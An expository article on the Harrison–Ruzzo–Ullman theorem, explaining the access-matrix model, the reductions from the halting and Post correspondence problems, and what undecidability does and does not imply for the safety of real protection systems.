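# What the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman undecidability theorem does and does not show about security

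## The access matrix and the question of safety

The Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman (HRU) theorem is a result in computer security theory about access control, the rules that determine which users and programs may read, change or run which files in an operating system. These rules usually let people pass access on to one another, so a right that one program holds may later appear elsewhere. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible set of rules, whether a given right can ever spread to a new place. Their paper (the HRU paper) also contains the model of access control in which the theorem holds, and the theorem means little without that model.

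### Protection before 1976

In *Protection* (1971), Lampson described the first purpose of protection as keeping one user's malice or error from harming the other users of a shared machine. The mechanisms for doing this had accumulated without much planning. A single system might have a privileged mode for its supervisor program, hardware registers that fenced off memory, access rules on file directories and a password at login, all unrelated to one another. Lampson thought this variety called for an abstract treatment, and the table he devised, the access matrix, is the basis of the HRU model.

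The machinery did not work very well either. In their 1975 survey of the field, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all ended with users able to write programs that got at information closed to them. Nobody had a complete method for building a large system free of such flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder also asked a question that sounds simple: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, one checks whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the rules for file X, then whether O'Hara can change who may change those rules, and so on upwards.

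Existing models were poorly suited to proving anything about O'Hara. Harrison and colleagues complained that the earliest ones only described how particular systems performed their checks, which left no way to determine which system best suited a given need. A later, broader model had no proofs about how a system behaves as a whole, and another had theorems but relied on programs whose effects nobody had formally specified. Harrison and colleagues wanted a model general enough to cover most real systems and precise enough to support a proof, so they left out everything about a computer except who has what access to which objects.

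### The model

A subject is anything that can act, typically a process (a running program). An object is anything a subject can act on, typically a file. Every subject is also an object, since one process may hold rights over another. A right is a label such as *read*, *write*, *execute* or *own*, and each system has a finite set R of them.

The access matrix, P, has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the cell P[s, o] lists the rights that subject s has to object o. A configuration of the system, (S, O, P), consists of the set S of subjects, the set O of objects, and the matrix P at one moment.

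The matrix changes only when some subject runs a command. A protection system, in the HRU paper's sense, is just a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command has a name, parameters that stand for subjects and objects, a list of conditions (possibly empty) and a list of operations. Here are two from the paper, lightly tidied:

```
command CREATE(process, file)
    create object file
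    enter own into (process, file)
end

command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

Any process may run CREATE, which has no conditions. CONFER_read takes effect only if the cell for the owner and the file already contains *own*. A condition can require that a cell contain a right but not that it lack one, so no command can begin "if Joe does not hold *write*". If a command has several conditions, all of them must hold. Its operations then run in order, with no branches, loops or calls to other commands. Harrison and colleagues made commands this simple to keep general computing power out of the model, but they prove the theorem by showing that the model has it anyway.

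There are six primitive operations:

| Operation | Effect on the matrix |
|---|---|
| enter r into (s, o) | adds the right r to the cell P[s, o] |
| delete r from (s, o) | removes r from that cell |
| create subject s | adds an empty row and an empty column for s |
| create object o | adds an empty column for o |
| destroy subject s | removes the row and the column of s |
| destroy object o | removes the column of o |

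A command can enter a right into a cell only if the cell's subject and object both exist, and it can create a subject or object only under a name not already in use. A system's rights and commands are fixed, but the number of its subjects and objects can grow without limit. *On Protection in Operating Systems*, the earlier conference version of the paper, remarks that limiting this number in advance would make the theory trivial.

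Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman argued that their model, though simple, could express almost every protection scheme then available, but UNIX was awkward to fit into it. A UNIX owner could open a file to everyone with one setting. No HRU command can enter a right for "all subjects", because a command has a fixed number of parameters and the number of subjects has no bound. They instead kept the mark for "anyone may read" in the cell where the file's own row meets its own column, which meant treating every file as a kind of subject. They pointed out that this is close to how UNIX stored the setting.

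### Sam, Joe and two files

The HRU paper's worked example has four rights, *own*, *read*, *write* and *execute*. Besides CREATE there are three CONFER commands, one each for *read*, *write* and *execute*, and three REMOVE commands with which an owner takes those rights back. No command confers *own*. At the start there are two processes, Sam and Joe, with no files and no rights:

| | Sam | Joe |
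|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | ∅ | ∅ |
| **Joe** | ∅ | ∅ |

Sam runs CREATE(Sam, Code). The first operation adds an empty column for the new file, and the second puts *own* into Sam's cell in it:

| | Sam | Joe | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | ∅ | ∅ | own |
| **Joe** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

Then comes CREATE(Sam, Data):

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | ∅ | ∅ | own | own |
| **Joe** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |

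Now Sam shares. CONFER_execute(Sam, Joe, Code) has one condition, that Sam own Code, and it holds:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | ∅ | ∅ | own | own |
| **Joe** | ∅ | ∅ | execute | ∅ |

Last, CONFER_read(Sam, Joe, Data):

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | ∅ | ∅ | own | own |
| **Joe** | ∅ | ∅ | execute | read |

Joe can run Code and read Data. He cannot pass either right on, because every CONFER command requires *own*, which he lacks. The model does not fix this order of events. Harrison and colleagues left the order of commands open because accesses and changes of privilege are unpredictable in real systems. A question about what may happen to the matrix is therefore a question about every possible sequence of commands.

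### Leaks and safety

The last matrix shows what Joe may do now, but the safety question is about how the matrix could change. Harrison and colleagues thought a user should at least be able to tell, before granting a right, whether doing so might lead to people getting that right who should not have it. Their formal version of the question has two steps.

A command *leaks* a right r from a configuration Q if, for some choice of parameters, its conditions hold in Q and one of its operations enters r into a cell that did not hold r just before. In symbols, let P′ be the matrix immediately before that operation and P″ the matrix immediately after. Then for some subject s and object o,

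r ∉ P′[s, o] and r ∈ P″[s, o].

We write Q ⊢ Q′ when some command turns Q into Q′. A starting configuration Q₀ is *unsafe* for r if there is a chain Q₀ ⊢ Q₁ ⊢ … ⊢ Qₙ, where n may be zero, and a command that leaks r from Qₙ. Otherwise, Q₀ is *safe* for r.

The first definition depends on a single operation, so a command that enters *read* and immediately deletes it still leaks *read*. This was deliberate. The HRU paper models reading a UNIX file this way, on the grounds that a real system would copy the data out between the two operations.

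Sam's first command put *own* into a cell that had not held it, so it leaked *own*. His third command leaked *execute*, and his fourth leaked *read*. He never gave anyone *write*, but he could have, and safety depends on what can happen. The starting configuration is therefore unsafe for all four rights, even though Sam only made two files and shared them with someone he chose.

Harrison and colleagues said that a leak need not be bad, since any interesting system has commands that enter rights somewhere. The word "leak" has its usual negative meaning only when someone hopes the right will not spread, and normally only after the analyst has removed trusted subjects. Their informal definition, that a right enters a place "where it did not exist before", is also ambiguous, because "before" can mean just before the leak or at the start.

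Some configurations are safe. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give a system in which one subject, alice, owns one file and nobody holds *read*. Only one of its six commands can add *read* to the matrix, and that command requires the giver to hold *read* to the same file. Nobody can therefore ever acquire *read*, so the system is safe for that right. It is unsafe for *own*, because alice can always create another file.

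### Undecidability

Going through alice's commands one by one settled her case. The theorem is about whether a general procedure could settle every case. A family of yes-or-no questions, called instances, is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the correct answer to every instance, and undecidable if no algorithm does (Poonen, 2012, *Undecidable problems*).

Floor tiling is an example. Suppose square tiles have a colour on each edge and must be laid without rotation, with matching colours touching. Given a finite list of designs and an unlimited supply of each, the problem is to decide whether the tiles can cover a floor that is infinite in every direction. Each list of designs is one instance. Some instances are easy. For example, a single design that is red on all four edges can cover the floor, but one that is red on the left and blue on the right cannot, because two copies can never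 sit side by side. Yet Robert Berger proved in 1966 that the family of all instances is undecidable.

The difficulty is that a search may never end. If a list of tile designs cannot cover an infinite floor, there is some finite square it cannot cover, and a search through larger and larger squares will find it. If the list can cover the floor in a repeating pattern, a search for repeating patterns will find one. But some lists cover the floor only in patterns that never repeat, and for those neither search ends. Checking safety is similar. Trying all sequences of commands, shortest first, will eventually find a leak if there is one, but if there is none the search may never end.

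Only a family of questions can be undecidable. For any single list of tiles, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. As Poonen observes, an algorithm for a single question therefore always exists, even if nobody knows which program it is.

Berger proved his result by reduction, which means mechanically translating every instance of one problem into an instance of another so that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first. He started from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm decides it. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program H that takes the text of any program x and stops exactly when x, running on its own text, does not stop. When run on its own text, H would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

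Berger's translation turns any program into a list of tiles that can cover the floor if and only if the program runs for ever. An algorithm that decided whether tiles can cover the floor would therefore also decide whether programs halt, and no algorithm can do that. A proof of this kind must translate a problem already known to be undecidable into the new one. Harrison and colleagues did this with access matrices instead of tiles. An instance of their problem consists of one protection system, one starting configuration and one right.

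The HRU theorem is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary protection system, starting configuration and right, and always stop with the correct answer to whether that configuration is safe for that right.

Some citations stay close to the theorem. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), a paper on the permission prompts of AI coding agents, says that whether a protection system can leak a right is undecidable in general. Others are looser. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, says that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that "the security of computer systems was undecidable in the ...". Bishop's next sentence corrects this by describing a system for which a fast algorithm exists. Taken alone, the quoted sentence replaces the entry of one right into one cell of a table with "security", and the family of all possible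 protection systems with "computer systems".

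## How the proof turns a computer into a table of rights

The HRU proof is a reduction from the halting problem. It translates any program into a protection system in which a particular right leaks if and only if the program finishes. Translating ordinary programs would be laborious, so Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman used Turing machines, the simple computers Turing defined for his own proof.

### Turing machines

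A Turing machine has a tape, which is a row of cells that starts at cell 1 and continues to the right without end. Each cell holds one symbol from a finite list that includes a blank, B. A head stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed table gives its next move for each combination of state and symbol. For example, the entry

δ(q, X) = (p, Y, L)

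means that if the machine is in state q and the head is on a cell that holds X, the machine replaces X with Y, goes into state p and moves the head one cell left. With R in place of L, the head moves right.

The machine starts in state q₀, on cell 1 of a blank tape. A machine that needs input can begin by writing it. The final state is q_f. Turing machines can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever enter q_f.

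### The tape as an access matrix

Harrison and colleagues represent each tape cell that the head has visited by a subject. The rights in their system are the machine's states, its tape symbols and two extra labels, *own* and *end*:

| On the tape | In the matrix |
|---|---|
| cell i | subject sᵢ |
| cell i holds the symbol X | X in (sᵢ, sᵢ) |
| the head is on cell j, and the machine is in state q | q in (sⱼ, sⱼ) |
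| cell i + 1 comes straight after cell i | own in (sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) |
| cell k is the furthest the head has been | end in (sₖ, sₖ) |

The right *own* records which tape cell comes next. The proof needs it because the matrix has no inherent order, and a command can recognise a subject only by the rights in its row and column.

The paper's example is a tape that begins W X Y Z, with the head on the second cell and the machine in state q:

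| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | W | own | ∅ | ∅ |
| **s₂** | ∅ | X, q | own | ∅ |
| **s₃** | ∅ | ∅ | Y | own |
| **s₄** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's table contains the entry above, δ(q, X) = (p, Y, L). The protection system then has this command, shown here with descriptive names for its two parameters:

```
command C_qX(left, here)
    if own in (left, here) and
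       q in (here, here) and
       X in (here, here)
    then delete q from (here, here)
         delete X from (here, here)
         enter Y into (here, here)
         enter p into (left, left)
end
```

Only s₂ holds q, and only s₁ owns s₂, so the conditions hold when *left* is s₁ and *here* is s₂, and for no other choice. Running the command gives:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
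| **s₁** | W, p | own | ∅ | ∅ |
| **s₂** | ∅ | Y | own | ∅ |
| **s₃** | ∅ | ∅ | Y | own |
| **s₄** | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | Z, end |

The tape now reads W Y Y Z, the head is on cell 1 and the machine is in state p, as the table requires.

A move to the right works the same way as long as the head stays on cells it has already visited. The command checks that the subject under the head holds the state and the symbol and owns the next subject, then gives the next subject the new state.

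If the head is on the last of those cells, there is no next subject for it to move to, and a different command has to make one. Suppose the head is on cell 4 in state q, and the table says δ(q, Z) = (p, Y, R). The command is:

```
command D_qZ(last, new)
    if end in (last, last) and
       q in (last, last) and
       Z in (last, last)
    then delete q from (last, last)
         delete Z from (last, last)
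         delete end from (last, last)
         enter Y into (last, last)
         create subject new
         enter B into (new, new)
         enter p into (new, new)
         enter end into (new, new)
         enter own into (last, new)
end
```

Its nine operations turn the bottom right corner of the matrix from a single cell containing Z, q and *end* into this:

| | s₄ | s₅ |
|---|---|---|
| **s₄** | Y | own |
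| **s₅** | ∅ | B, p, end |

The new subject is a blank tape cell with the head on it. The last operation is easy to overlook, and Harrison and colleagues left it out of the conference version. Without it, no subject owns s₅, so the head can never move back left.

Each entry in the machine's transition table becomes one command if the head moves left and two if it moves right. A machine with five states and four symbols needs eleven rights and at most forty commands.

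### Why the right leaks exactly when the machine finishes

A safety question covers every order of commands, so the proof would fail if some order could produce q_f when the machine never reaches that state. Harrison and colleagues rule this out by showing that at most one command can run at any point.

The starting configuration has one subject, s₁, with the rights q₀, B and *end* to itself. Every command deletes one state right and enters one, so the matrix always contains exactly one state right. By the same reasoning, no cell ever holds two symbols, and *end* is always in exactly one place. The single state right therefore determines the head's position, the machine's state and the symbol under the head, and the machine's table has at most one move for that state and symbol. If the move is to the right, the subject under the head either owns a next subject or holds *end*, never both,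 so only one of the two commands for that move can run.

The protection system can therefore only replay the machine's run, move by move. If the machine reaches q_f, the command for that move enters the right q_f into a cell that did not hold it, which is a leak. If the machine never reaches q_f, no command ever enters that right, and the starting configuration is safe for it. So an algorithm that decided safety for every protection system would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

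Tripunitara and Li found a small gap in this argument. If a machine's starting state is also its final state, it has finished before making a move. But q_f is then in the matrix from the beginning, no command runs and nothing leaks, so the translation gives the wrong answer. They fix this by checking for this case first and translating only machines that start in another state.

### What the proof needs

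The construction relies on three features of the HRU model, and Harrison and colleagues themselves showed what happens without two of them.

One requirement of the proof is unlimited creation, because the tape grows by adding one subject at a time. If a system has no create operations, its matrix never grows and can take only a finite number of forms, so an algorithm can in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues proved that safety without creation is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The proof is much the same as before, except that the whole tape is in the matrix from the start. They concluded that a real machine's limited resources make safety decidable, but not easy to decide.

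The proof also needs commands with several operations. The command that extends the tape creates a subject and labels it before any other command can run. If every command contained just one operation, a new subject would start with an empty row and column. Since commands cannot test for the absence of a right, a later command meant to label the new subject could just as well label an old one, and the matrix could no longer represent the tape cells as distinct. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides safety for all such single-operation systems, but they also called these systems "not terribly realistic". Even Sam's CREATE command has two operations.

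Finally, commands must check several conditions at once. The left-move command checks three, in two cells of the matrix, because it has to find the head, read the symbol there and identify the neighbour on the left. The HRU paper leaves open whether fewer conditions would be enough.

The proof also uses deletion, since each move removes the old state and the old symbol. However, undecidability does not depend on deletion.

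### A computation, not a sharing policy

The left-move command makes no sense as an access rule for sharing files. It gives a process the right p over itself if it owns a second process that holds q and X over itself, and the second process then loses q and X. The "rights" in the construction do not let anyone read, write or run anything, and a leak of q_f reveals no secret.

The difficulty of the safety question comes entirely from the machine that the commands encode. For example, a machine can check each even number from 4 upwards and enter q_f at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Translating this machine into commands gives a protection system that is safe for q_f if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. An analyst's failure to decide whether that system is safe would reflect the difficulty of a problem in number theory rather than anything about file sharing.

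In *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) call the HRU construction deliberately artificial and say its assumptions were impractical for real systems. By contrast, they argue that the features every implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures most internet traffic, needs, such as stored sessions, counters and retry loops, already form a general-purpose computer. They support this with an outline of a proof and two working demonstrations on the OpenSSL library, one of which bypasses a check on encryption strength. If they are right, a security mechanism can gain computing power without anyone designing it to. But their examples are protocol code, so they do not show whether the access rules of a working system could encode a computation.

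The commands in the proof are bizarre, but the evidence suggests that the theorem can also affect systems without bizarre features.

### Undecidable without deletion

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman end their paper by asking which features of a protection system make safety undecidable. Harrison and Ruzzo took up the question in *Monotonic Protection Systems* (1978). They removed the delete and destroy operations, so that no right, subject or object ever disappears, and allowed each command at most two conditions. Safety remained undecidable. It becomes decidable if each command has at most one condition and delete and destroy are still excluded. Neither case limits how many subjects the commands may create or how many operations a command may contain. A UC Davis lecture outline on the theorem (2026) still gives the boundary in terms of these restrictions.

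The Turing machine construction does not work without deletion. After the first move, the old state would still be in the matrix next to the new one, commands for both could run, and the system would no longer follow the machine. The proof for systems without deletion therefore starts from the Post correspondence problem instead, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Safety Analysis in HRU*.

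The Post correspondence problem is a puzzle about dominoes with a string of letters on the top half and another on the bottom. Given a finite list of designs and an unlimited supply of each, the task is to lay some of them in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same word. For example, if one design has *a* over *ab* and another has *ba* over *a*, laying them in that order spells *aba* on both halves. A list containing only the design *ab* over *a* has no solution, because the top is always longer. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can decide, for every list, whether a solution exists.

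The puzzle suits a system without deletion because laying a row of dominoes never requires anyone to erase one. Here is a simple way to translate it. The starting configuration has one subject, r, which holds the right *tips* to itself. Each design gets a command that lays it. For *a* over *ab*, the command is:

```
command LAY_1(x, y, t, u, v)
    if tips in (x, y)
    then create subject t
         create subject u
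         create subject v
         enter a into (x, t)
         enter a into (y, u)
         enter b into (u, v)
         enter tips into (t, v)
         enter same into (t, v)
end
```

Each new subject stands for a letter. The top word is one chain of subjects leading away from r, and the bottom word is another. The letters are the links in each chain. The right *tips* marks the current ends of the two chains, where the next domino goes. The right *same* in a cell (t, v) means that the letters after t and the letters after v form the same string, which is trivially true when no letters follow either one.

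Other commands then compare the words from back to front. For the letter *a* there are two:

```
command BACK_TOP_a(x, t, v)
    if same in (t, v) and a in (x, t)
    then enter owe_a into (x, v)
end

command BACK_BOTTOM_a(x, y, v)
    if owe_a in (x, v) and a in (y, v)
    then enter same into (x, y)
end
```

The first command steps back over an *a* in the top word and records that the bottom word needs a matching *a*. The second command steps back over an *a* in the bottom word and clears that record. The letter *b* has its own pair of commands. If the commands reach the start of both words at the same time, *same* appears in the cell (r, r), and a last command then enters a right called *win*.

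Subjects can lay dominoes in any order and can extend the same row in two different ways. This doesn't affect the result, because every letter has exactly one predecessor, so stepping back from a pair of tips always retraces the row that led to them. The starting configuration is therefore unsafe for *win* if and only if the puzzle has a solution. No command deletes anything, and none has more than two conditions. Only the comparison needs the second condition, because a command there has to check both the progress so far and the next letter.

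Like the commands that moved the tape head, these are not a sharing policy, so both proofs use systems nobody would build. But the 1978 result rules out the argument that the theorem doesn't apply to a system because its commands are simple. Creating an object and giving someone rights to it in the same step is ordinary, and so are rules with two conditions. In the example system with alice, whoever grants *read* must hold both *own* and *read*. In a natural example from the HRU paper, one subject may read a file indirectly if a second subject can read it and the first holds a suitable right over the second. A designer whose rules have these features cannot conclude from them alone that a general method for deciding safety must exist.

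Harrison and Ruzzo's result also means that ignoring deletions does not by itself make safety decidable. Tripunitara and Li remark that systems without deletion seem to have little practical use in themselves, but that analysts have used them to approximate realistic ones. Because commands cannot test for the absence of a right, this approximation usually errs on the side of caution by making a system look more permissive than it is. To make safety decidable, the analyst needs some further restriction, such as one condition per command or a limit on creation.

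An undecidable class can still contain many systems whose safety is easy to decide. The system around alice allows unlimited creation, has a command with two conditions and deletes rights, yet a few lines of reasoning settled whether *read* could spread in it. Harrison and colleagues did find one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm answers every safety question, but they built it to simulate a computer. Neither their proof nor the 1978 one identifies a system in actual use whose safety is hard to decide.

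## All systems, one system, one question

In the HRU theorem, the commands, the starting configuration and the right can all vary from one instance to the next. Someone analysing a real system usually knows the commands in advance, and often the starting configuration too. The theorem's implications for that person depend on how much is already fixed.

### All systems

If neither the system nor the question is fixed, the theorem rules out a universal safety checker. Denning writes in the textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982) that any program proposed as one must, for some systems, either make mistakes or run for ever. A program can avoid this by sometimes answering "don't know" or by accepting only certain kinds of system.

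To keep readers from concluding too much from their theorem, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman included a comparison with grammars early in their paper, before presenting their model. A context-free grammar is a list of rules that defines which strings of symbols are valid in a language. It is ambiguous if its rules allow the same string to be read in two ways. A careless grammar for arithmetic, for example, lets 9 − 4 − 3 mean either (9 − 4) − 3, which is 2, or 9 − (4 − 3), which is 8. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous. But Harrison and colleagues pointed out that one can write a grammar for a particular programming language, such as Algol, and prove that it is unambiguous.

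Compiler writers also had a partial test, the LR(k) test. Every grammar that passes is unambiguous, though some unambiguous grammars fail. Most programming languages have grammars that pass, so the undecidability of the general question does little harm. Harrison and colleagues wanted an equally useful test for protection systems, but they had only their algorithm for commands with a single operation, and they expected a better one to be very difficult to find. Their analogy with grammars is therefore only partly encouraging, since in 1976 nobody had a comparable test for protection.

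### One set of commands

The theorem leaves open the possibility that each protection system has its own algorithm, which handles all of that system's starting configurations, even if no single algorithm handles every system. This would be nearly as good in practice, because the designers of an operating system fix its commands once, while the matrix differs between installations and changes from day to day.

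Harrison and colleagues showed that this hope fails too, using a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. Its tape starts with a description of the other machine and that machine's input, and it imitates that machine's moves one at a time. Its own transition table is the same whichever machine it imitates.

The translation from the HRU proof turns that one table into one fixed set of commands. The program to be imitated goes into the starting matrix, as labels on the chain of subjects that represents the tape. The earlier Goldbach example built the search for a counterexample into the commands. Here that search would be a pattern of rights in the starting matrix, and a different pattern would make the same commands run a different program. An algorithm that could decide, for every starting matrix, whether these commands ever leak the right q_f would solve the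 halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Harrison and colleagues concluded that even an infinite collection of algorithms, one for each system, could not cover all systems.

Many other sets of commands do have an algorithm for deciding safety. Sam and Joe's system is a trivial case. Any process can create a file and then confer *read*, *write* and *execute* on itself, so a starting configuration is unsafe for all four rights if it contains at least one subject. If it contains none, no command can do anything. The algorithm only has to check whether the configuration contains a subject.

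Tripunitara and Li settled the system around alice only for the starting configuration in which she owns one file, but their six commands allow a general answer. Anyone may create a subject or an object, and the creator receives *own*. An owner may destroy what it owns, or hand its *own* right to someone else and lose it. A subject that holds both *own* and *read* to an object may grant *read* to another subject. Under these commands, a starting configuration is unsafe for *read* if and only if some object has both an owner and a reader.

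To see why, suppose an object has both an owner and a reader. If they are different subjects, the owner grants *own* to the reader. The reader then creates a new subject and grants it *read*, which is a leak. Now suppose no object has both. An object without an owner can never gain one, because only an owner can grant *own*, so nobody can grant *read* on it. An object without a reader can never gain one, because only a subject that already holds *read* on it can grant that right. Newly created objects have no readers, so *read* never enters a new cell. A program can run this test on a matrix of any size by checking each column once.

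One sentence in the HRU paper's conclusion obscures this difference between sets of commands. Harrison and colleagues write that there is no hope of an algorithm that certifies an arbitrary configuration of an arbitrary system, "or of all configurations for a given system". If "a given system" means every system, the sentence is false. It contradicts the paper's own algorithm for single-operation systems, and an earlier passage where they say they have not ruled out algorithms that cover every situation in a given system. The universal machine supports only the weaker reading, that some systems have no such algorithm.

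Harrison and colleagues immediately added that their result should not discourage anyone trying to verify an operating system. Such people, they said, had surely realised already that they would have to work on special classes of systems or on single cases. They also said that their positive result was no cause for celebration. The grammar analogy, the universal machine and these remarks all appear in the conference version too, so none of them was added later to weaken the original claim, though some writers still missed them.

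An algorithm for deciding safety under one set of commands may also be useless in practice. Harrison and colleagues observed that there is no limit to how hard a computable problem can be, and therefore no limit to how hard it can be to decide safety, even among protection systems where it is decidable.

### One question

Whether the theorem applies to a particular system depends on what "system" means. If it means a single instance, with its commands, starting configuration and right all given, the theorem does not apply, because there is only one question to answer and only a set of questions can be undecidable. If it means a set of commands, the theorem can apply, because for some sets no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting configuration.

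A single instance also raises the question of whether anyone can prove the answer. Mathematicians sometimes also call a single statement "undecidable" if a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Poonen notes that "independent" describes this well enough, which leaves "undecidable" free for families of questions. The two ideas are connected through a difference between leaks and safety.

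The sequence of commands that produces a leak proves that an instance is unsafe. As Denning explains, a program can therefore list all the unsafe instances. At step n, it takes the first n instances in some fixed numbering, tries every sequence of up to n commands on each, and prints any instance that leaks, so every unsafe instance is eventually printed. The program can't finish checking each instance before starting the next because it might never finish checking one of them.

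No program can list all the safe instances and only those. If one existed, a programmer could run it alongside the program that lists the unsafe instances. Any given instance would eventually appear on one of the two lists, which would show whether it is safe. This procedure would decide safety for every instance, which the HRU theorem rules out.

In a formal theory, a proof is a finite text that a program can check against the axioms and rules of inference. A program can therefore print everything the theory proves by generating all possible texts and keeping the valid proofs. A theory is sound here if it never proves an unsafe instance safe. A program can list the instances that a sound formal theory proves safe, but no program can list all the safe instances and only those, so every such theory misses some. An argument that Poonen gives for undecidable problems in general shows that it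 misses infinitely many. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add those as special cases and have a decision algorithm.

Denning, Denning and colleagues, including Harrison and Ruzzo, worked out these limits in *Proving Protection Systems Safe* (1976), within months of the HRU paper. Denning's textbook sets out their results. The argument from lists shows that a missed instance exists but doesn't identify it, so they also showed how to construct one, a protection system that searches for a proof of its own safety and leaks a right if it finds one.

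Take a theory T, and number all Turing machines M(1), M(2), … and all instances of the safety problem P(1), P(2), …. The construction has three ingredients:

- The HRU translation turns machine number i into instance number f(i), so that M(i) halts if and only if P(f(i)) is unsafe.
- For any instance P(i), a machine can go through all the theorems of T and halt if it finds the statement that P(i) is safe. Let g(i) be the number of this machine. Then M(g(i)) halts if and only if T proves P(i) safe.
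- The recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that use their own text, supplies a number j for which M(j) halts if and only if M(g(f(j))) halts.

Let p be the instance P(f(j)). Then

T proves p safe ⇔ M(g(f(j))) halts ⇔ M(j) halts ⇔ p is unsafe.

If T proved p safe, the search would succeed and p would be unsafe, so T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, it does not prove p safe, the search never succeeds, and p is safe.

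This last step proves that p is safe, but it relies on the soundness of T, which T does not prove. Anyone who trusts T can add the safety of p as a new axiom. As Denning points out, a safe instance that cannot be proved safe in one theory may therefore be provable in another. The enlarged theory also has a safe instance that it cannot prove safe, and so does every later enlargement.

The same thing happens with ZFC, the axioms mathematicians ordinarily use. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, uses a Turing machine that searches systematically for a contradiction in ZFC and halts only if there is one. The HRU translation turns this machine into an instance that is safe if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians believe, then the instance is safe, but ZFC cannot prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a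 consistent ZFC cannot prove its own consistency.

Such an instance need not be enormous. bbchallenge's wiki page *Logical independence* covers Turing machines whose behaviour the standard axioms cannot settle. Its table begins with a 7,910-state machine from 2016 and reaches 230 states in October 2026, with a machine that Elliot Glazer found using ChatGPT. With a small addition to let the tape grow in both directions, the HRU translation turns a machine with 230 states and two tape symbols into fewer than a thousand commands, and the starting matrix has a single cell.

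Shiraishi studied a problem in physics that shows how little decidability can guarantee. A grid of quantum particles is frustration-free if all neighbouring pairs can be in their lowest energy state at once. Shiraishi proved that for each number d, which measures the complexity of a single particle, there is a grid size for which checking that size alone gives the answer for all sizes. The question is therefore decidable for each d. But no algorithm can compute a sufficient size from d, and for at least one d, ZFC cannot prove that any particular size is sufficient. A decision algorithm exists for that d, but nobody can prove in ZFC which one it is. An analyst with a single safety question can be in the same position. Either a program that prints "safe" or one that prints "unsafe" is right, but the analyst may be unable to prove which.

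These instances are unprovable because they encode a search through proofs, which is no reason to expect that safety is unprovable under the rules of an ordinary file system. Denning likewise notes that, despite the incompleteness result, rules of inference may still be able to generate smaller but still interesting classes of safe systems.

### Decidable but hard

Safety is decidable when no command can create anything, but the number of matrices to check can be enormous. Take a system with 3 rights, 5 subjects and 10 objects, where the objects include the 5 subjects. The matrix has 5 × 10 = 50 cells, and each cell may or may not contain each of the 3 rights. That makes 150 yes-or-no entries and

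2¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁵

possible matrices. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

Memory is much less of a problem. To find out whether the commands can turn matrix A into matrix B in at most 2¹⁵⁰ steps, a program can try every possible matrix M as a halfway point. For each M, it checks whether A can become M in half that number of steps and whether M can become B in the other half. It makes each of these checks in the same way, halving again until only single steps remain. At any moment it has to store only one halfway matrix for each level of halving, which is 150 levels of 150 bits, or about three kilobytes. The problem therefore needs only polynomial space, although the running time is even worse than that of a plain search. The HRU paper's result that safety without creation is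 PSPACE-complete means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem that needs only polynomial space. Denning reports that many researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

The 10⁴⁵ figure is an upper bound, and a given system may fall far below it. If the commands in this example also never delete or destroy anything, every command that changes the matrix fills at least one of the 150 entries, so at most 150 changes can happen. An analyst can run every possible command repeatedly until nothing changes. With twenty commands of three parameters each, one round takes 20 × 10³ = 20,000 checks, and 150 rounds take three million.

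PSPACE-completeness describes how the difficulty of deciding safety grows across the whole family of systems without creation. People may still often be able to find a short proof where a mechanical search would take too long. Whether they can depends on the class of systems. For single-operation commands, the difference between proving a leak and proving safety reappears on a smaller scale.

A command with twenty parameters might check that each pair of the twenty subjects is linked by a certain right and, if so, enter the right r somewhere. The system is then unsafe for r if and only if the starting matrix contains twenty subjects all linked to one another. Among 100 subjects there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of twenty. But someone who has found such a group can prove the leak by naming it, and a reader needs to check only 190 pairs. To prove safety, one must show that no such group exists,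 and there is no known way to do that briefly in every case.

Harrison and colleagues used this example, with any number in place of twenty, to show that the problem for single-operation systems is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer, here "unsafe", has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Harrison and colleagues thought it likely that no proof system could guarantee short proofs of safety for these systems.

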